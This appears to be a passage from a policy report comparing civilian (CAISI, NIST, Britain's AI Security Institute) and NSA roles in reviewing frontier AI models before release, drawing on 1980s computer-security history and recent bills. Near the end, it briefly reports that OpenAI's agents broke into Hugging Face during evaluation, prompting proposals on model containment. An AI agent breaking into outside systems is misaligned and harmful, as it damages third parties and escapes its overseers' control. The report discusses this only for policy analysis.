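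Later that month the White House fired Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to sources cited in *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Brennan Center found that CISA had lost a third of its staff by June, while the NSA had largely escaped deep cuts. A large agency that the military depends on may be harder to weaken than a small office in the Commerce Department.

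Moving the review to a civilian agency would therefore not protect it from political pressure. The main advantage of a civilian agency is that it can usually publish its methods and results. If CAISI suddenly rated Heron as far more dangerous than a similar model, other testers could repeat the work and show that the rating made no sense. That protection disappears if the White House can stop CAISI from publishing. Congress could require publication and give the agency's head a fixed term. It could also try to limit the president's power to dismiss the head, though the Supreme Court has been weakening such limits.

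### Models that a spy agency has examined

In Tech Policy Press, Hickok also predicts that hardly any foreign government will rely on the NSA's verdict on an AI model, and that the review will push other countries towards alternatives. Writing about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, argues more broadly that American technology sells partly because customers believe American companies are free of government control.

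Neither offers sales or procurement figures showing that customers left because of the NSA's role. Duffy reports that Chinese open-weight models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. But she wrote soon after the designation and months before the order, so those downloads can't be a reaction to the review, and the Chinese models were also much cheaper. The Chinese developer Z.ai used the June shutdown of Anthropic's models in its advertising, but the shutdown bears on the fear of losing access, which a customer can have without worrying about spies.

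The aftermath of the Snowden leaks is better evidence that distrust of the NSA can have serious consequences. In 2014 the German government said it would end a contract with the American phone company Verizon, partly because of concerns about the NSA. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down the main agreement for transferring personal data to the United States because American agencies had access to the data.

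But forecasts of those costs have been unreliable. In 2013 Daniel Castro, the think-tank analyst who later opposed restrictions on AI codebreaking, estimated that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. They may have lost some sales, but they kept growing in Europe. By 2022 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent of the European cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group. Many customers may have distrusted the NSA but still bought American products because they were better or easier to use.

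The leaks were also about the agency collecting people's data. Testing Heron for hacking ability doesn't give the NSA access to what a German company later types into it. After Dual_EC_DRBG, though, the company might reasonably fear that the agency had persuaded Alder to add a hidden weakness, or had found flaws in German software and kept them for its own use.

The history of encryption suggests that an NSA examination doesn't have to deter foreign users. In 2003 the agency approved the Advanced Encryption Standard for protecting American secrets, and people worldwide continued to use it. Two Belgians had designed it, and it had won NIST's open competition, so nobody had to rely on the NSA's judgment of its strength. Foreign governments could get similar assurance about AI models by having their own institutes test them, as Britain's already does. Germany would have more reason to trust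 Heron if German testers had examined it too and could confirm that the version they tested was the one on sale.

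## Ways to divide the work between civilian and intelligence bodies

American officials argued over how much power the NSA should have over civilian technology long before AI models became a concern. In the 1980s, they disagreed about who should oversee the security of the government's own computers. The White House gave the NSA control, Congress took much of it away, and NIST then signed an agreement that seemed to give some of it back.

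### Who was in charge of civilian computers

In September 1984 President Reagan signed a directive titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. It made the NSA's director the "National Manager" for the security of government computers and telecommunications, with authority to "review and approve all standards". The directive covered both classified data and unclassified data whose loss could harm national security. The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) could issue computer security standards only if a cabinet-level steering group approved them. The Commerce Secretary, who was responsible for the bureau, had no seat in that group.

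The NSA had sought this role. EPIC's web page *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes a memo in which an assistant to the agency's director wrote that the NSA had "engineered" the directive.

The NSA had a decent case, because civilian departments were protecting their computers badly. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), surveyed 25 systems in 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable. Defence officials argued that nobody was coordinating civilian security and that the NSA had the experience to do it, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, the report by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (1987) on the bill that followed. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step. But a GAO official also warned Congress that it might confuse agencies about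 who was in charge, because existing laws gave some of the same duties to civilian bodies.

Critics were more worried about secrecy. Defence and intelligence bodies had 12 of the 22 votes on the committee that wrote the detailed policies. Representative Jack Brooks complained that the NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". In October 1986 the National Security Adviser, John Poindexter, gave him new evidence by issuing a policy that would have created a category of "sensitive but unclassified" information. Some people feared the policy would extend to private contractors. Poindexter's successor withdrew it in March 1987, after negotiating with Congress.

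The *Computer Security Act of 1987* (U.S. Congress, 1988) put the National Bureau of Standards in charge of security standards for sensitive but unclassified federal data. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only where it found them suitable. The law did not cover classified systems or certain military and intelligence ones. The president could overrule a civilian standard, but could not delegate that power and had to notify Congress and publish a notice. To stop a standard, the NSA would therefore have to persuade the president to overrule it publicly.

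In 1989 NIST and the NSA signed an agreement on how to apply the law. Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, testified for GAO that the agreement appeared to give the NSA more than the advisory role Congress had intended. A working group with three members from each agency would review plans for new security techniques before NIST disclosed them. If the agencies could not settle an issue within 60 days, either could take it to the Defense and Commerce Secretaries. It could then go to the president through the National Security Council. Nobody could act on the issue until it was resolved.

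| Arrangement | Seats | What happened in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 directive | Defence and intelligence bodies had 12 of 22 on the main committee | The NSA's director approved standards, under the Defense Secretary and the steering group |
| 1987 Act | The NSA had at least 1 of 13 on an advisory board | The Commerce Secretary decided, unless the president publicly overruled the decision |
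| 1989 agreement | The NSA had 3 of 6 on a working group | NIST had to wait until the agencies, their cabinet secretaries or the president settled it |

The 1989 agreement gave the NSA no formal veto, but delay would mostly hurt NIST, the agency trying to get something done. The same rule would have even more force in an AI review, since 60 days is twice the government's whole period of access under Executive Order 14409. NIST said that the group would discuss only proposed research, not finished standards. Socolar thought that the NSA could still cause serious delays, though he allowed that NIST might use its authority firmly in practice. NIST does not seem to have done so with digital signatures, since heavily censored documents released later suggest that the NSA dominated the group's work on that standard. Most companies then ignored the standard.

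In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush revised the 1984 directive, and the National Security Council (1992) later released part of the new text. NIST (1991) told federal agencies that the law and the revised directive had made it clear that NIST would look after unclassified systems and the NSA national security systems.

This division did not prevent the Dual_EC affair, because a legal right to reject advice is of little use to a body that cannot judge the advice. NIST was free to turn down the NSA's generator but lacked the expertise to assess it.

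### A civilian front door

The Biden administration gave civilians the lead role in AI testing. In October 2024 the White House issued a national security memorandum that made NIST's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, AI developers' main contact in government. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release for risks from hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own. Under the memorandum, the NSA was to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of models' hacking ability, and the Energy Department was put in charge of nuclear risks.

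Under those rules, Alder Labs would have taken its hypothetical model, Heron, to the civilian institute. The NSA might also have run secret tests, but it would have had to send the results to the institute within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed. The institute would have told Alder about any serious danger that either body found. The memorandum had no rule for resolving disagreements between the two, but this mattered less because it created no official label for dangerous models. Any agency considering using Heron could still have tested it separately, so the NSA could have been both a reviewer and a customer here too.

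In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to coordinate the agencies. According to NIST, it brought together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update*, a set of slides from March 2026, lists CAISI as the chair and calls it a "central hub" for testing across the government. The AI newsletter item *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes TRAINS as a rapid-response group. Through the taskforce, an NSA hacker, a nuclear scientist and a biologist can all examine the same model without the developer having to deal with each agency separately.

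CAISI gets its access through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI reached theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, four weeks before Trump signed the order on model review.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave it models with weakened safeguards or none, which few outside testers get. The agreements also supported testing in classified environments, with evaluators from other agencies. Officials could therefore get secret tests of unreleased models without putting the NSA in charge. But NIST did not say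 how many of the evaluations took place before release, or how many used classified systems.

CAISI's main weakness seems to have been a lack of authority, not skill. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as widely respected. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. Neither the companies nor the rest of the government had any legal duty to listen to the centre. It apparently tested Anthropic's new models days before the June export ban, but its results had little influence on the decision. The Commerce Department had removed details of the three new agreements from its website in May without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its reports on models.

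### Britain's institute and GCHQ

Britain's AI Security Institute also has no direct regulatory powers, but it has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, even counting a loan that raises CAISI's money this year from $10 million to about $15 million. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered and none from CAISI. This is some evidence that the British testers are more effective, though companies choose what to include and would have to leave out anything classified.

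The institute's known links to GCHQ are the appointment of a former GCHQ chief AI officer as its interim director in September 2025 and its work with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, which gives the institute a separate route to the top of government. None of these links gives GCHQ control of the institute's tests or the power to decide which models are dangerous.

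Britain has therefore brought intelligence experience into a civilian body with fairly few drawbacks. A director who has worked at GCHQ should know what the agency can contribute and when to ask for its help. The institute's intelligence links have not stopped it from publishing detailed results, including those on Mythos Preview.

They do leave the problem of vulnerabilities unsolved. If Heron found a flaw in a German company's software during a British test, the company would want to know whether the institute would tell it before telling anyone at GCHQ. The institute may get on well with developers partly because it cannot block their products. Its record is a good guide to how well a civilian body can test models with intelligence help, but not to how companies would treat that body if its findings could block a release.

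### What Senator Warner's bill would do

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the most detailed plan for a permanent NSA role. The law firm Faegre Drinker summed it up as a mandatory NSA review, but the text of the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) divides the work more evenly than that suggests:

- A new board inside NIST would develop a process for determining which capabilities pose a serious risk. The heads of NIST, CISA, the NSA, Commerce and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies. Members would need security clearances.
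- At least 21 days before release, a developer would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to the model, including its weights.
- The NSA would offer guidance based on its tests, which the developer could ignore.
- The developer would also have to register the model with NIST, under rules that let it contest the need to do so.
- A developer that did not give the NSA access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. It could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access within seven days of a warning.

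Under this bill the NSA could insist on seeing Heron but could not stop Alder from releasing it three weeks later. A civilian board, rather than the NSA's director, would decide by majority vote what makes a model dangerous. Alder would also have a way to argue that the rules do not cover its model, which it does not have under the June order. But the bill does not limit how many members each official can appoint, so it does not settle how many votes the NSA would have.

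The bill would let operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure use a secure NSA facility to find out how an unreleased model would affect their systems. Unlike the August framework, the bill does not exempt open-weight models from its definition of a frontier model.

The bill does much less about the NSA's conflict of interest. Its section on testing neither requires the NSA to delete its copy of Heron nor forbids the agency to use that copy for spying. Other sections call for reports on whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process can handle flaws in AI systems and whether faster discovery of flaws by AI changes the case for disclosing them. But the bill does not require the NSA to tell a router manufacturer about a flaw that Heron finds during a test.

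The minimum fine may also be too low. A developer that refused to cooperate for a year would owe at least $36.5 million, which a large AI company might well pay to keep its weights away from the government.

### Other proposals

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a programme of mandatory reviews in a different body, the Energy Department. The department has long experience with secret weapons research, and spying on foreign networks is not its main work, but its expertise in hacking is less obvious. Hawley supported Trump's June order and told reporters that he "would go farther", according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

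Two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also welcomed the order and asked Congress to make the review mandatory. Writing the order into law would presumably preserve the NSA director's role, though neither group's leader specifically praised it.

**Strengthening CAISI** has support from both parties. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would put the centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. The bill would also make the centre harder to abolish and help it recruit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the centre could then do roughly its present job "maybe a little bit better". The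 bill would not require anyone to act on the centre's findings.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already drafted a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and make it a separate office within the Commerce Department. But the draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). According to Transformer, the bill had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress because most Democrats objected to overriding state laws.

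Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and may resist findings that an American product is dangerous. The objection is fair, but moving CAISI to the War Department would put it under the same secretary as the NSA and remove much of the benefit of having a separate civilian tester.

**Independent auditors** are another part of the Great American AI Act. CAISI would license private organisations to examine models, and every leading developer would need to have one as its auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Private auditors could grow faster than a government office and would have no use for Heron as a spying tool. But if developers could choose their auditor, the auditors would have a conflict of interest, since a strict one might lose customers. They would also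 need security clearances to learn what foreign hackers can do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence in place of trust in institutions, which applies to reports from both private auditors and the NSA.

Some critics prefer **no review before release**. Londoño, who thinks an unclear framework is worse than none, comes close to this position. Developers know their own models best, and delaying a release also keeps good models from defenders. The government could still test models once they are on sale, as CAISI does with Chinese ones, without delaying their release. But attackers would get the model at the same time as the testers.

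The timing of the review is also a problem for its supporters. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them, so no check at release could have prevented the break-in. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to respond by amending another AI bill to include rules on containing models.

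Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have asked the White House for a comprehensive and better coordinated approach to AI safety and cyber defence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They addressed their letter to the Director of National Intelligence, as chair of the White House taskforce on AI, and to the president's science adviser.

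### Four possible roles

An intelligence agency could take part in reviewing AI models in four main ways. It could be an adviser, answering questions from a civilian body that runs the tests and makes the decisions. It could be a joint tester, examining the model alongside civilians. It could be the lead tester, running the main tests and judging the results, but without the power to prevent a release. Or it could have a veto over releases.

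| | Adviser | Joint tester | Lead tester | Holder of a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Civilians may get the agency's conclusions without the evidence | Combines secret hacking tests with civilian work on other dangers | Strong on hacking, weaker on biology and unintended goals | The same, but a mistake can keep a safe model off the market |
| Speed | Quick, if the advice has a deadline | Slower, because two bodies have to compare results | Quick for hacking | Possibly very slow, because waiting costs the agency little |
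| Openness | Civilians can publish most of their work | Civilians can publish their own part | Most results stay secret | The reasons for a refusal probably stay secret too |
| Conflict of interest | The agency can slant its advice | Civilian testers may notice a slanted result | The agency chooses the tests and may keep a copy of the model | The agency can also demand favours in return for approval |
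| Means of appeal | The developer can challenge the civilian body's reasons | The civilian chair can hear a complaint | None, unless a law creates one | An outsider with a clearance, or the president, has to be able to overrule the agency |
| Supporters | The authors of the 1987 Act, for computer standards | Senator Budd, Representative Himes, Uren | The Trump administration and, with limits, Senator Warner | No bill described above |

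The less competent the civilian body is, the larger the adviser's role becomes. NIST's outside advisers made much the same point about encryption after the Dual_EC affair. CAISI could judge the NSA's advice on AI models much more easily with $100 million in funding than with $15 million.

Joint testing has the widest support among people who have commented on the AI review. Budd, Himes and the newsletter writer Uren all wanted both civilians and intelligence agencies to take part. It is also the closest to what TRAINS was already doing. But when the testers disagree, one side usually has to prevail. The board that oversaw Huawei's test centre in Britain worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the last word. An arrangement can look joint while one member makes every difficult decision, so Alder would need to know which member that is.

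The Trump administration and Warner both give the NSA the main role in testing, but they differ over who defines a dangerous model. The June order leaves the definition to the NSA's director, while Warner gives it to the civilian board. Under his version, the NSA could not favour itself by lowering the threshold just to get a model it wanted. This safeguard would be weaker if the board relied on the NSA for all its technical evidence.

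None of the bills gives an intelligence agency a formal veto over the release of models. The nearest thing to public support for one comes from Axios columnist VandeHei, who broadly approved of the approach behind the reported rejections of models. The best argument for a veto is that the NSA might have good evidence it could not show to whoever would otherwise make the decision. For example, a source inside a foreign intelligence service might tell the NSA that the service was waiting to use Heron against American hospitals as soon as Alder published the model's weights. Advice alone might not stop the release, and nobody could undo it afterwards.

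The 1987 Act suggests a way to handle such a case without giving the agency the final decision. Congress let the president overrule civilian experts on computer standards, but only if the president acted personally and gave public notice. A similar law for AI could let the NSA ask for a short delay that ended automatically unless the president confirmed it. The notice could name the model without explaining the evidence, so Alder would at least know who had stopped Heron.
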